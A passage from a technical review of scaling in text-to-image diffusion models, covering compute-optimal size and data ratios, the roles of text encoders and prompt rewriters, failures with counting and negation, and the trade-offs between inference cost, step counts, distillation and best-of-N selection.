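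The direction of the trend varies with the network that supplies the features. KID and KDD use the same calculation, but the ratio rises with Inception's features (KID) and falls with DINOv2's (KDD). Inception is the least trustworthy of the three networks, because FID, which also uses its features, has often disagreed with human judgement. The case for extra parameters is therefore somewhat stronger than it would be if all the metrics counted equally. Still, the evidence for any trend is thin, because each is based on only five model sizes and the team reports no margin of error.

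The best guidance scale falls as ABRA models grow and train for longer, most clearly on metrics that compare sets of pictures. Mei and colleagues had seen the same decline with size in their U-Nets. This is probably because guidance compensates for a weak response to the prompt. A better model needs less compensation, so strong guidance reduces the variety of its pictures with little benefit.

The scores in the table use the best guidance scale for each model and metric, but this choice doesn't seem to cause the overall improvement. When Chickering and colleagues refitted their curves at each fixed guidance scale, the rate of improvement with compute was much the same, apart from a mild decline at high guidance for CMMD and CLIPScore.

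### Why studies disagree about size and data

An earlier study gave different advice. Liang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers*, trained models of 1 million to 1 billion parameters on 108 million captioned images at 256 by 256 pixels, with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. At each budget they trained several sizes, drew a parabola through the losses and took its lowest point as the best size. These points gave

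N_opt = 0.0009 · C^0.5681 and D_opt = 186.85 · C^0.4319

so the model should grow faster than the data. D counts text tokens here as well as image tokens. The next table shows what each study's exponents mean for a developer with a hundred times more compute.

| Study | Size exponent | Data exponent | Growth in parameters | Growth in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 0.568 | 0.432 | 13.7× | 7.3× |
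| Chickering and colleagues | 0.495 | 0.505 | 9.8× | 10.2× |
| Ge and colleagues, learning rate adjusted to size | 0.505 | 0.484 | 10.2× | 9.3× |
| Ge and colleagues, one learning rate | 0.588 | 0.392 | 15.0× | 6.1× |

The last two rows suggest an explanation. Ge and colleagues fitted their law twice, on matched families of models. In the first family, they adjusted the learning rate and related settings to each model's width and depth. In the second, every model used the learning rate that worked best for a small model. The second family seemed to show that parameters should grow much faster than data. Another method of finding the optimum gave almost the same contrast, with a size exponent of 0.481 for the first family and 0.581 for the second.

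A badly chosen learning rate can distort a scaling law because it harms some model sizes more than others. Without adjustment, the best rate for these models varied by a factor of six as they became wider, and it fell as they became deeper. Any single rate therefore leaves some sizes with a higher loss than necessary, and the apparent optimum moves towards the sizes that the rate suits. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended to diffusion transformers a set of rules that prevents this by changing the learning rates and initial weights as a network widens. The ABRA team used similar rules.

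Liang and colleagues trained every size at a learning rate of 0.0001, and they list their single set of training settings as a possible source of bias. Their size exponent is close to the one Ge's team obtained under similar conditions, so the learning rate is the most likely cause of the disagreement. However, nobody has tested this by repeating the Liang experiment with adjusted rates.

Differences in model size and architecture may also contribute. For the budgets Liang's team tested, its equations put the best models at about 4 million to 42 million parameters. These are all smaller than the smallest ABRA model, which the Luma team dropped because it didn't fit the pattern of the others. Architecture also affects the size exponent, which fell from 0.56 to 0.54, with no change in the learning rate, when Liang's team supplied the prompt through cross-attention instead of placing text and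 image tokens in one sequence.

The size exponent also depends on which loss is fitted, even in the ABRA data. The main fit uses the loss of the averaged parameters on a fixed set of test images. A fit to the raw training loss, which varies greatly from batch to batch, gives a size exponent of 0.54, or 0.40 if it includes the smallest model. So the evidence for equal growth depends partly on having a smooth measurement. Equal growth is still the better supported of the two prescriptions, because two teams with very different architectures reached it after adjusting the learning rate to model size.

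Liang and colleagues tested their law by training a model of 958 million parameters with 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, 250 times their largest earlier budget. Its loss closely matched the prediction. This is good evidence that loss can be forecast from compute, but weak evidence for how the law divides compute between model size and data, because a model half or twice the optimal size has almost the same loss. To test that division, they would have had to train a smaller and a larger model with the same budget and check whether both did worse.

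In practice, the two laws also disagree less than the difference in their exponents would imply. For the 958-million-parameter model, the Liang equations give about 273 tokens per parameter. Of every 377 tokens in their training sequences, 256 are image tokens, so that is about 185 image tokens per parameter, close to ABRA's 165 for pictures of that size. The two laws diverge only as compute grows. Starting from the same 2-billion-parameter model, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise the recommended size to about 20 billion parameters under one law and 27 billion under the other. By the formula of Ge and colleagues, an error of that size wastes about 4% of the compute.

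Their formula differs more from ABRA in the level of the optimum, which it puts at about 80 image tokens per active parameter for a model with 2 billion active parameters. A model of that size in their family has 11 billion parameters in total, so the two parameter counts are not equivalent. At equal compute, the formula's predicted loss is only 0.06% higher at 160 tokens per active parameter than at 80, a difference smaller than its typical error of 0.19%. Still, both teams' results put the optimum well above the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

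Developers also use scaling laws to plan large models before training them. *HunyuanVideo* (2024) describes a 13-billion-parameter video generator from Tencent. Its developers first fitted scaling laws to image generators with 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters, and they estimate that planning a model's scale this way can cut the compute it needs by up to a factor of five.

### From loss to pictures that people would prefer

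Liang and colleagues also fitted a scaling law to image quality, which they measured by FID with CLIP features instead of Inception features. FID fell as C^−0.234, or by about 42% for each tenfold increase in compute. The fitted curve drops from about 91 at their largest regular budget to 25 at the budget of the 958-million-parameter model, close to that model's measured score. A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 6%, so a small change in loss can accompany a large change in image quality.

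The guidance scale complicates this fit. The team tested four scales on models trained with 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The highest, 10, gave the best FID, and they then made it their default. If larger models need less guidance, as they do in the ABRA family, a scale chosen on small models would give the largest model a worse FID than it could reach, and the true improvement with compute could be greater. FID still improved steadily at all four scales.

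The measured improvement depended on both the reference pictures and the captions. FID also improved against COCO photographs, but more slowly than against pictures like the training data, so the gap between the two scores widened as compute budgets grew. Some of what a model learns from extra compute is therefore specific to its training data. With short lists of tags in place of the detailed captions, and the same images, FID fell by 39% per tenfold increase in compute instead of 42%. This difference is small at first but accumulates over several such increases.

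No study has tested these laws against human preferences. The closest is another fit by Liang and colleagues, in which scores from ImageReward and HPSv2.1, two models trained to predict human preferences, rose predictably with compute, as did GenEval scores. But ImageReward has done worse than chance on puzzles about matching prompts to pictures, and a smooth rise in its scores does not show that people would notice or value the difference. The metrics in the ABRA experiment give different best ratios of data to parameters, and only human ratings of models trained at different ratios could show which metric to follow.

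The laws also describe models straight after their main training, and later tuning might widen or narrow the gap between large and small models. Chickering and colleagues expect a different text encoder or autoencoder to shift their results, and they tested only one optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters).

These studies are also limited in model size. ABRA stops at 2 billion parameters, and the *Chimera* models reach 4 billion active ones. *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) covers models of up to 8 billion parameters but does not estimate the best size for a given budget. At ABRA's ratio of image tokens to parameters, a denoiser of 20 billion parameters, the size of Qwen-Image's, would need 4 trillion image tokens, or about 3.9 billion images at 512 by 512 pixels. Training it would take 4.8 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 50 times the compute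 of the largest ABRA run.

At that scale, a developer may run short of good images before running short of compute. The largest ABRA model had gone through its image collection almost four times by the time it reached 200 tokens per parameter, whereas the main Liang runs and all the runs behind the *Chimera* laws used each image at most once. If a model learns less from a repeated image than from a new one, a shortage of images would change the best balance between size and data. Liang and colleagues list this as an open problem for their law, and the ABRA experiment did not vary the size of the collection.

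## Prompt fidelity and which part of the system is enlarged

The ABRA models' rising CLIPScores suggest that more training compute improves prompt fidelity as well as image quality, but those models all shared one text encoder. Developers could also try to improve prompt fidelity by enlarging that encoder or adding a language model that rewrites the prompt first. In 2022, the text encoder seemed the best part to enlarge. Later experiments suggest that a large denoiser can do much of the encoder's work, and some of the biggest gains of 2026 came from prompt rewriters.

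### The text encoder and the denoiser in 2022

Google's Imagen generates a 64-by-64-pixel image and enlarges it with two further diffusion models. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested which part of the system to scale up. One set of experiments kept the U-Net at 300 million parameters and compared text encoders of different sizes, including five versions of the language model T5, the largest with 4.6 billion parameters. The other increased the U-Net from 300 million to 2 billion parameters. Both changes improved the trade-off between FID and CLIPScore over a range of guidance scales, but larger text encoders improved it more. Larger encoders also add little computation to training, because a developer can encode every caption once and store the result.

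The T5 encoders grew roughly a hundredfold and the U-Net less than sevenfold, so the experiment does not show that adding a parameter to the text encoder helps more than adding one to the denoiser. A second result from the same work suggests that a large encoder needs a large enough denoiser. The team's 300-million-parameter U-Nets did badly on DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts it had written in eleven categories, so it had to train 1-billion-parameter U-Nets to compare encoders there. With these larger U-Nets, raters preferred images made with the largest T5 encoder to those made with CLIP's much smaller text encoder in every category, although the two encoders had performed about equally on COCO captions.

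In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) enlarged the whole generator. Their model, Parti, has an encoder that processes the prompt and a decoder that predicts image codes one by one, and its parameter count includes both. COCO FID fell from 14.10 at 350 million parameters to 10.71 at 750 million, 8.10 at 3 billion and 7.23 at 20 billion. Only the decoder changed between the 350-million and 750-million models, growing from 12 layers to 36, so that improvement did not come from a larger text encoder.

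The team also showed people pictures from the two largest models for more than 1,600 prompts, with five raters per pair. The majority judged the 20-billion-parameter model's picture the better match for 62.7% of prompts and the more realistic one for 56.8%. The last increase in size therefore helped fidelity more than realism, even though it had barely moved the FID. (Each picture was the best of 16, as ranked by a separate model, so the figures describe the generator and the ranking model together.)

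Parti also did not use a large ready-made language model. Yu and colleagues found that training its encoder on ordinary text before training the full system lowered the loss of the 3-billion-parameter model only marginally. Imagen's encoder stayed frozen, so the U-Net had no access to anything in the prompt that the encoder failed to express. Parti's encoder kept learning from captioned images, which may be why its initial weights mattered less.

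### Wider or deeper denoisers

Li, Zou and colleagues at Amazon (2024) tested denoiser size with tighter controls in *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained U-Net denoisers of 0.4 to 4 billion parameters with the same autoencoder, 354-million-parameter text encoder and 250 million images. Training ran for up to 600,000 steps of 2,048 images each, at 256 by 256 pixels. Their main measure was TIFA, the share of questions about the prompt's details that a question-answering model answers correctly from the picture.

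The design of the U-Net mattered as much as its size. Researchers widened the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2 from 0.9 to 2.2 billion parameters and compared it with the 2.4-billion-parameter U-Net of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). SDXL's network reached a TIFA score of 0.82 within 150,000 steps, a third of the steps the widened network needed and a sixth of those the original needed. Its score later rose to 0.84, clearly above those of the other two. Widening raised the score at a given number of steps, but each step took so much more compute that the widened network needed more compute overall than the original to reach the same score.

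Stable Diffusion 2 applies cross-attention to the text on the full-resolution grid and on coarser ones, with one transformer block at each level. SDXL applies it only after the grid has shrunk by a factor of two or four, and has ten blocks at the coarsest level. TIFA's questions mostly concern large objects. A network can determine the identity and placement of such objects on a coarse grid, which requires less computation.

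Starting from SDXL's design, Li and colleagues then changed width and depth separately. Scores rose as the first layer widened from 128 channels to 384, which took the network from 0.4 to 3.4 billion parameters. Even the narrowest version scored higher than Stable Diffusion 2's U-Net, which has twice as many parameters. Scores also rose as the number of transformer blocks on the coarsest grid went from 2 to 14, and the gain per added parameter was larger than from widening. A network with four blocks at each of the two coarser levels scored almost as high as SDXL's, with 45% fewer parameters and 28% less computation. When the team increased both width and depth, to 4.1 billion parameters, the score was barely higher than SDXL's.

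The researchers describe this as a limit to scaling "under metrics like TIFA". That qualification matters because the limit could come from the test. The question-answering model makes mistakes, and once most images pass most questions, a better denoiser can't score much higher.

### Captions and the fitted functions for alignment

Better captions helped a small denoiser about as much as a larger denoiser would have. Li and colleagues had a captioning model write five descriptions of each training image, then trained with either the original web caption or one of the five, with equal probability. After 250,000 steps, Stable Diffusion 2's U-Net scored 0.835 on TIFA with the added captions and 0.810 without them. SDXL's much larger network scored 0.84 in the main comparison. ImageReward rose from 0.345 to 0.524. FID worsened slightly, from 17.9 to 18.9, and CLIP similarity hardly changed (0.269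 to 0.270), so neither of these older metrics showed the benefit.

The content of the training images mattered more than their number. The 250 million training images had been filtered from a billion web images, and a model trained on the full billion scored no higher on TIFA. Adding a second clean collection of about 350 million images, with machine-written captions for both collections, did raise the score. With this data, SDXL's U-Net passed 0.82 on TIFA within 100,000 steps and stayed ahead of the smaller network.

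To summarise such results, the team fitted three functions for the TIFA score S:

S = 0.47·C^0.02  S = 0.77·N^0.11  S = 0.64·D^0.03

C is training compute in billions of operations. D is dataset size in millions of image-noun pairs, with each distinct noun in an image's captions counted once. N is the parameter count. The paper gives N in millions, but the formula yields possible scores only if N is in billions.

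The exponents are small, so the score rises slowly. Ten times the compute raises it by 4.7%, for example from 0.80 to 0.84, and twice as many image-noun pairs raise it by 2.1%. Doubling the parameters appears to raise it by 7.9%, but the size function overestimates the score at the upper end of the tested range. It predicts 0.90 for the 4.1-billion-parameter U-Net, which scored slightly above 0.84, and a perfect score at about 11 billion parameters. Because the score cannot exceed 1, a power law can fit it only over a limited range, so the functions describe the tested networks but are not a sound basis for choosing a much larger one.

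### Transformers take over work from the text encoder

*Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation*, by much the same team, repeated the experiment with transformers of 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. It compared three designs with the earlier U-Nets, again using the same text encoder and images.

| Design | How the text enters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | Cross-attention in every block | At 3B, still below Stable Diffusion 2's 0.9B U-Net |
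| LargeDiT | Cross-attention in every block | Level with that U-Net at 1.7B; better at 4.4B; no further gain at 7.6B |
| U-ViT | One sequence with the image tokens | Matches SDXL's 2.4B U-Net at 2.3B; little further gain at 3.1B or 3.7B |

A transformer of a given size is therefore not automatically better than a U-Net, and both of the better transformer designs stopped improving with size within the tested range. The training set-up may explain much of this plateau. Each model had processed about 1.2 billion images, or 315 billion image tokens. That is 137 tokens per parameter for the 2.3-billion-parameter U-ViT but only 41 for the largest LargeDiT, while the best ratio for ABRA models at this resolution was 165. All sizes also used the same learning rate, which may have held some back. Longer training might have shown more benefit from the extra parameters.

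U-ViT's advantage over the other transformers appeared only at around 2 billion parameters, and the researchers think this is because of how it handles text. The cross-attention designs give every block the same fixed output from the text encoder. U-ViT instead processes the text tokens alongside the image tokens and updates them in every block, so the denoiser in effect continues encoding the text.

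The team tested this by training the text encoder along with the denoiser. All the cross-attention models improved, and so did a U-ViT of 0.6 billion parameters. The 2.3-billion-parameter U-ViT gained little, as one would expect if it was already adapting the text by itself. When trained with the smaller U-ViT, the 354-million-parameter encoder also did about as well as frozen T5 encoders, including one more than ten times its size. This weakens the lesson of Imagen, whose frozen encoder and cross-attention made it depend unusually heavily on the encoder's output.

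A more direct test removes information from the encoder's output and checks whether the pictures get worse. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, ran this test on three diffusion transformers, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein. For each word of a prompt, they gathered unrelated sentences with the same word in the same position and averaged the text encoder's outputs for that word across them. The average keeps the word's meaning and position but loses any information about the rest of the prompt, such as which of two boxes is white.

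The researchers gave these averages to the unmodified denoisers, and a vision-language model rated the pictures about equal to normal ones in quality and fidelity, even for prompts about counts, positions and colours. The denoisers distinguished "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box". When the averages also left out each word's position, simple prompts still worked but complex ones often failed. So these denoisers seem to reconstruct the prompt's grammar from the words and their order.

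The experiment undermines the usual argument for a bigger text encoder, which is that it represents relations between words that the denoiser could not work out. Large encoders may still be useful, because the averaged word meanings came from the original encoders and a smaller one might supply poorer meanings. Spingarn and colleagues also left out DrawBench's prompts with misspelled and rare words, because the image models often failed on them. Broad knowledge of language should help most on those prompts.

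### Enlarging the prompt rewriter

A denoiser can learn to follow only what its training captions describe. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, measured how much a caption y conveys about its image with a quantity they call grounded perplexity gain:

GPG = Σ [log p(y_t | image, earlier words) − log p(y_t | earlier words)]

The probabilities come from a vision-language model, and the sum runs over the caption's content words. A phrase that can be guessed without the picture adds nothing to the sum, while a specific detail, such as the exact position of a red cup, adds a lot.

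The ByteDance team trained the image model BAGEL 15 times on the same images with different styles of caption. Longer plain-language captions that restated the same facts barely changed the final loss, but it was lower with structured captions, which had separate fields for the scene, each object's attributes and position, and the relations between objects. Across all 15 runs, the loss fell almost linearly as GPG rose (correlation −0.98). In the Amazon team's earlier transformer experiments, too, information per caption seemed to matter more than length.

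Users do not write structured captions, so a language model has to produce them. Chen and colleagues trained one version of Qwen-Image, whose denoiser has 20 billion parameters, to accept these captions. They kept that model fixed and used six sizes of the language model Qwen3.5, with no special training for the task, to rewrite users' prompts as structured captions. On GenEval++, a harder test of objects and their attributes, the score rose from 46.4% with a rewriter of 0.8 billion parameters to 86.8% with one of 397 billion.

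Those figures come from rewriters that reason at length before answering, and exaggerate the effect of size at the lower end. The smallest model often fell into repetitive loops before it had written a valid prompt, and it did better without the reasoning. Part of the 40-point rise therefore comes from larger models producing valid prompts more often.

The next table separates the effect of rewriting from that of structured prompts. The GenEval 2 column gives Soft-TIFA scores, and CoReBench tests composition and reasoning.

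| Version of Qwen-Image | GenEval | GenEval 2 | DPG-Bench | CoReBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt, no rewriting | 0.87 | 33.8 | 88.3 | 58.9 |
| Official rewriter | 0.91 | 52.8 | 87.2 | 74.7 |
| Retrained, plain-language rewriter | 0.91 | 56.2 | 87.8 | 76.1 |
| Retrained, structured rewriter | 0.94 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 85.2 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because the image model and the rewriter received the same training images and amount of training in both rows. Structured prompts added 16 points on GenEval 2. (The official rewriter's row mostly uses a later release of Qwen-Image than the first row, so the gap between those two rows is only approximate.) DPG-Bench scores changed least, probably because the benchmark's long prompts already state most of what a rewriter would add. Training the 397-billion-parameter rewriter for the task also raised a judge model's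 ratings on a ten-point scale, from 8.3 to 9.0 for matching the prompt and from 4.9 to 7.6 for the structure of the picture.

*Qwen-Image-PE* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared the effect of the rewriter's size with the effect of how much information was in the captions it learned from. The image model, Qwen-Image-2.1, was kept fixed, and each rewriter in the table learned from the same 50,000 examples. The score is the overall result on Qwen-Image-Bench, which covers quality, aesthetics, fidelity to the request, realism and creativity.

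| Rewriter | Captions it learned from | GPG of its prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.4 |
| 9B | Least informative | 14 | 44.7 |
| 9B | Second level | 41 | 51.4 |
| 9B | Third level | 87 | 55.4 |
| 9B | Most informative | 170 | 57.3 |
| 2B | Most informative | – | 49.6 |
| 397B | Most informative | – | 59.9 |

Moving from the least to the most informative captions raised the score by 12.7 points, and moving from the smallest to the largest rewriter raised it by 10.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that information density gave the largest gain. That ranking depends heavily on the starting points, because both ranges begin with rewriters that made the pictures worse than no rewriting at all. Compared with the user's own prompt, the 9-billion-parameter rewriter with the best captions gained 2.9 points, and enlarging it to 397 billion parameters added another 2.6. The ranges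 also differ in size, since the information grew twelvefold and the rewriter about 200-fold. The safer conclusion is that a rewriter that adds too little information makes the pictures worse, whatever its size, and that a very small one can do so even with good examples.

Rewriter size did affect prompt fidelity. The benchmark's score for matching the request was 14.8 points higher with the largest rewriter than with the smallest. After further training by reinforcement learning, the largest rewriter raised Qwen-Image-2.1's score from 54.6 to 62.6. In the same comparison, Google's Nano Banana 2.0 scored 62.4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 65.9.

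### Does a larger rewriter make a larger image model?

The gains from better prompt rewriters required no change to the denoiser or its parameter count. The denoiser could already draw the better pictures but had lacked a good enough description, so some failures that seem to come from the image model are caused by the prompt.

A 397-billion-parameter rewriter greatly enlarges the whole system, since it is almost 20 times as large as Qwen-Image's denoiser and running both requires memory for both. The denoiser, however, needs far more computation. The rewriter uses 17 billion parameters per token and runs once, so even a 10,000-token answer takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. A hundred passes of the denoiser over the 4,096 tokens of a 1,024 × 1,024-pixel picture take about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, nearly 50 times as many.

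A model's advertised size depends partly on which components are counted as part of the model. The parameter count of HunyuanImage 3.0 includes the part that interprets the prompt. If a separate rewriter did that job, the advertised size would be smaller, but the pictures might be no different. A useful test of whether size improves prompt fidelity is to compare denoisers with the same rewriter, or with none.

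Most fidelity tests check only whether the requested things are present, so their scores rarely reflect what a prompt rewriter adds. If the prompt is "a cup on a table", an image of a candlelit café would pass most of these tests as long as it included a cup on a table.

### Counting, spatial relations, negation and lettering

Early models had trouble with four kinds of instruction, including counting, and Parti's developers documented all of them. Their 20-billion-parameter model could reliably draw up to seven objects of one type. For "ten red apples", the eight top-ranked pictures contained six to eleven apples, and only one had ten. Prompts that gave numbers for two types of object, such as two baseballs and three tennis balls, failed almost completely.

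Increasing model size improved counting somewhat. For "four cats surrounding a dog", the 20-billion-parameter Parti drew the right number where smaller versions did not, and Li and colleagues show similar improvements from wider and deeper U-Nets, though both results are sample pictures rather than measured rates. Strong models now seem to handle simple counts well, since human raters passed about 95% of their GenEval pictures when the prompts were rewritten. Scores on GenEval 2 show that counts combined with other requirements are harder. The rewriter improved these scores greatly with no increase in the denoiser's size, possibly because a structured prompt can list each object with its own position, so the denoiser can draw five listed objects without having to interpret the word "five". Even so, the best score in the table above is 72.5, so many errors remain.

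Spatial relations followed a similar course. Parti often placed one object above or below another correctly, but its choice between left and right was usually random. The experiment with averaged word meanings shows that newer transformers can recover which object is on top of which from word order alone. Giving explicit positions helps further. Chen and colleagues trained BAGEL on structured prompts with progressively more fields, and its GenEval 2 score rose from 46.8 to 48.7 when they added a bounding box for each object. Adding depth and the relations between objects in another step raised the score from 52.9 to 55.2. Both gains are modest, and each comes from a single training run, but they suggest that layout information can partly substitute for a bigger network.

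Negation is the least well measured of the four. When asked for a plate without bananas beside a glass without orange juice, Parti drew both the bananas and the juice, and its ranking model placed the few pictures without bananas near the bottom. Captions mostly describe what a picture contains, so training provides few examples of a named object being absent. If the training data lack such examples, size alone looks like a poor remedy, whereas a rewriter can leave the bananas out of the prompt. Neither TIFA's categories nor GenEval's templates include negation, so higher scores on those tests don't show whether larger models handle it better or whether current ones still fail.

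Lettering is one of the abilities that improved most clearly with size. When raters compared Parti's two largest versions, prompts that asked for writing or symbols were among those where they most preferred the 20-billion-parameter model's match to the prompt. It spelled "Very Deep Learning" correctly on a road sign, where the 3-billion-parameter model made errors. The larger model still got a few characters wrong in many simple prompts, and more in crowded scenes. Recent systems attempt whole posters, and the rewriter also helps with these. With Qwen-Image's denoiser fixed, Chen and colleagues show posters and pages of dense text that become more accurate and better arranged at each stage of the rewriter's training. Those are selected examples, and a rewriter can settle only the wording and its place on the page, since the denoiser has to form the letters.

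## Image quality at a fixed cost of generation

When a large and a small denoiser run for the same number of steps, the large one uses more computation per picture. A company that generates millions of pictures may care more about quality for a given amount of computation than for a given number of steps. *Accelerating Inference in Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models* (2026) breaks the computation for a picture down into the number of times the denoiser runs and the computation each run takes. A smaller model uses less computation per run, so for the same total it can take more steps or make several pictures to choose from.

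### Smaller models with more steps

Mei and colleagues tested this trade-off with their U-Nets of 39 million to 5 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 600 million image-text pairs for 500,000 steps of 2,048 images each. If a picture counts as 1,024 tokens, as it does for ABRA, the small models were heavily overtrained, since the 83-million-parameter model was trained on about 12,600 tokens per parameter and the 5-billion-parameter one on about 210.

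With 50 denoising steps, larger models made better images. FID on COCO fell from 23.8 at 223 million parameters to 21.0 at 2 billion and 20.1 at 5 billion, while the CLIP score rose only from 0.310 to 0.314.

The next table shows how many steps each model can run with a fixed amount of compute. One unit is the compute used for one step of the 866-million-parameter model, which is the size of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

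| Model | Cost of one step | Steps for a budget of 3 | Steps for a budget of 6 | Cost of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83M | 0.13 | 23 | 46 | 6.5 |
| 223M | 0.30 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 866M | 1 | 3 | 6 | 50 |
| 5B | 5.17 | 0 | 1 | 259 |

At a budget of 3, the 83-million-parameter model had the best FID, and smaller models often beat larger ones at other budgets too. The team tried eight guidance scales for every combination of model and step count and kept the best, so a poorly chosen scale does not explain the result.

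Much of the small models' advantage comes from how few steps the large ones could run. A budget of 6 allows the 5-billion-parameter model one step, and a single step from pure noise gives a blur however good the denoiser is. The advantage disappears once the small models stop improving. Going beyond 50 steps did not lower FID, so the 83-million-parameter model gains nothing from a budget above 6.5, and the 223-million-parameter model gains nothing above 15. Only larger models can benefit from more computation, and with enough of it they produced better detail.

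The pattern was the same with three samplers. DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, usually gave worse pictures than the standard DDIM with few steps. DPM-Solver++, which estimates each step more accurately, generally gave better pictures than DDIM, though it was tested only up to 20 steps.

Small models did less well on tasks that depend on fine detail. Mei and colleagues fine-tuned the family for super-resolution, enlarging pictures fourfold. With the same amount of computation, smaller models had better FID up to 20 steps, and larger models had better FID beyond that. Longer fine-tuning did not let the small models catch up. The team also used DreamBooth, which teaches a model to draw a particular subject. In the sample pictures, models with 318 million parameters or more were clearly better than those with 223 million or fewer.

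The team collected no human ratings because it had more than 1,000 variants to compare, so its text-to-image results at equal compute are based on FID and sample pictures. Lee and Pak found with Stable Diffusion 1.5 that COCO FID can get worse as extra steps make pictures cleaner. Small models take more steps at equal compute, so this flaw would worsen their scores and probably didn't create their advantage. The equal-compute comparisons also didn't measure prompt fidelity, which is a bigger gap in the evidence.

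The cost units also leave out the text encoder and autoencoder, which together have 1.65 billion parameters and run for every picture, so shrinking the denoiser saves less in practice than the table suggests. *SANA 1.5* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for a different model family. A SANA model with 0.6 billion parameters took 0.9 seconds per picture, and one with 1.6 billion took only 1.2 seconds.

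### When four steps are enough

Distilled models make good pictures in a few steps, which removes the small models' main advantage. Mei and colleagues distilled their own U-Nets to work in four steps. Distillation improved four-step FID at every size and made generation roughly five times faster for small and large models alike. At a cost of 7 or 8, however, the distilled 866-million-parameter model was only about level with the undistilled 83-million-parameter one. The team concluded that distillation does not change the trend.

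In that comparison, only the large model is distilled. If both are distilled, four steps take about 0.5 units of compute with the 83-million-parameter model and 4 units with the 866-million-parameter model. The small model still uses much less compute, but spending the savings on more steps no longer improves quality, because four was already the best number for the distilled models. For a single picture, the sensible choice is then the largest model that can run four steps within the compute budget, provided that the larger model is still better after distillation. Few-step models therefore weaken the practical lesson of the original experiment, although its measurements still hold for undistilled models.

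The number of steps greatly affects how long released models take to generate a picture. Xie and colleagues timed three models on one A100 graphics processor. FLUX.1 Schnell, a few-step model with 12 billion parameters, took 2.1 seconds per picture, while FLUX.1-dev, which is the same size but uses more steps, took 23. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with only 2 billion parameters, took 4.4 seconds. Schnell also had the highest GenEval score, at 0.71, compared with 0.67 for FLUX.1-dev and 0.62 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The models were trained differently, so these scores do not isolate the effect of size. Cutting 40 steps to 4, as in the distilled Qwen-Image-2.0, saves about as much computation as making the denoiser ten times smaller.

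Pruning can also reduce the compute needed to generate an image. Xie and colleagues cut a 4.8-billion-parameter SANA model to 1.6 billion by removing its least important layers, then trained it for another 100 steps. Its GenEval score fell only from 0.693 to 0.672. A model of the same size trained from scratch scored 0.664, but a gap of 0.008 is too small to mean much on GenEval.

### Choosing the best of several pictures

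Another way to use spare computation is to generate several pictures from different random noise and keep the best. An object that lands in the wrong place early in denoising tends to stay there, so extra steps usually don't correct it, but starting from new noise gives the model another chance to place it correctly. Xie and colleagues saw no clear visual improvement in SANA's pictures beyond 20 steps.

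The SANA model with 4.8 billion parameters scored 0.81 on GenEval with one picture per prompt and 0.96 when a judge model chose from 2,048. Its score for positions rose from 0.59 to 0.96. With selection, a 1.6-billion-parameter SANA model scored higher than the larger model did with single pictures, and even Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved from 0.42 to 0.87.

Each candidate behind these gains took 49 trillion operations to generate and another 9 trillion to judge, so choosing from 2,048 required about 2,400 times the computation of generating one picture without judging it. At the reported speed, generation alone would take one A100 more than two hours per prompt. The judge was also trained on two million examples that GenEval's own software had labelled, so part of the gain may reflect GenEval's particular rules, including its mistakes.

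Stopping at the first acceptable picture takes much less computation. In *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter verifier check each picture and ran the generator again only after a rejection, with a limit of four or five pictures.

| Generator | GenEval, one picture | GenEval, with retries | Average pictures made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.746 | 0.827 | 2.0 |
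| FLUX.1 Schnell | 0.665 | 0.818 | 2.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.678 | 0.799 | 2.1 |

Retrying has a limit, which depends on how well the verifier separates right from wrong. Suppose a model draws a prompt correctly with probability q, and the verifier accepts a share τ₁ of correct pictures and τ₀ of incorrect ones. With unlimited retries, the odds that the accepted picture is correct are

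q/(1 − q) × τ₁/τ₀

If the model generates a correct picture two times in three, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct pictures and 30% of incorrect ones, the odds that a picture is correct rise from 2 to 1 before verification to 6 to 1 (86%) after acceptance. Getting an accepted picture takes 1.4 attempts on average, and a larger budget cannot raise the 86% success rate. For a prompt that the model gets right once in 20 attempts, the same verifier raises the success rate from 5% to only 14%.

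The verifier in the table had also been trained for GenEval. With a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter verifier, Z-Image-Turbo gained about 0.06 instead of 0.08. On the harder GenEval 2, where the GenEval-trained verifier rejected most pictures, retrying raised the score only from 30.4 to 34.6. Even choosing the best of five pictures with the benchmark's own scorer gave only 48.7, while the reported score for a system that also planned and rewrote prompts was 63.5. So on long prompts, a better prompt seems to help more than another attempt with the original.

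Human labels show more clearly which errors can be fixed by choosing among several pictures. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version of the same size tuned by reinforcement learning on GenEval's automatic score, using 398 new prompts. When the prompt did not specify a position, a person looking through up to three pictures from the original model found a correct one about as often as the tuned model produced one on a single try. When the prompt did specify a position, a person found a correct picture among eight from the original model for only 52% of prompts, while a single picture from the tuned model was correct for 92%.

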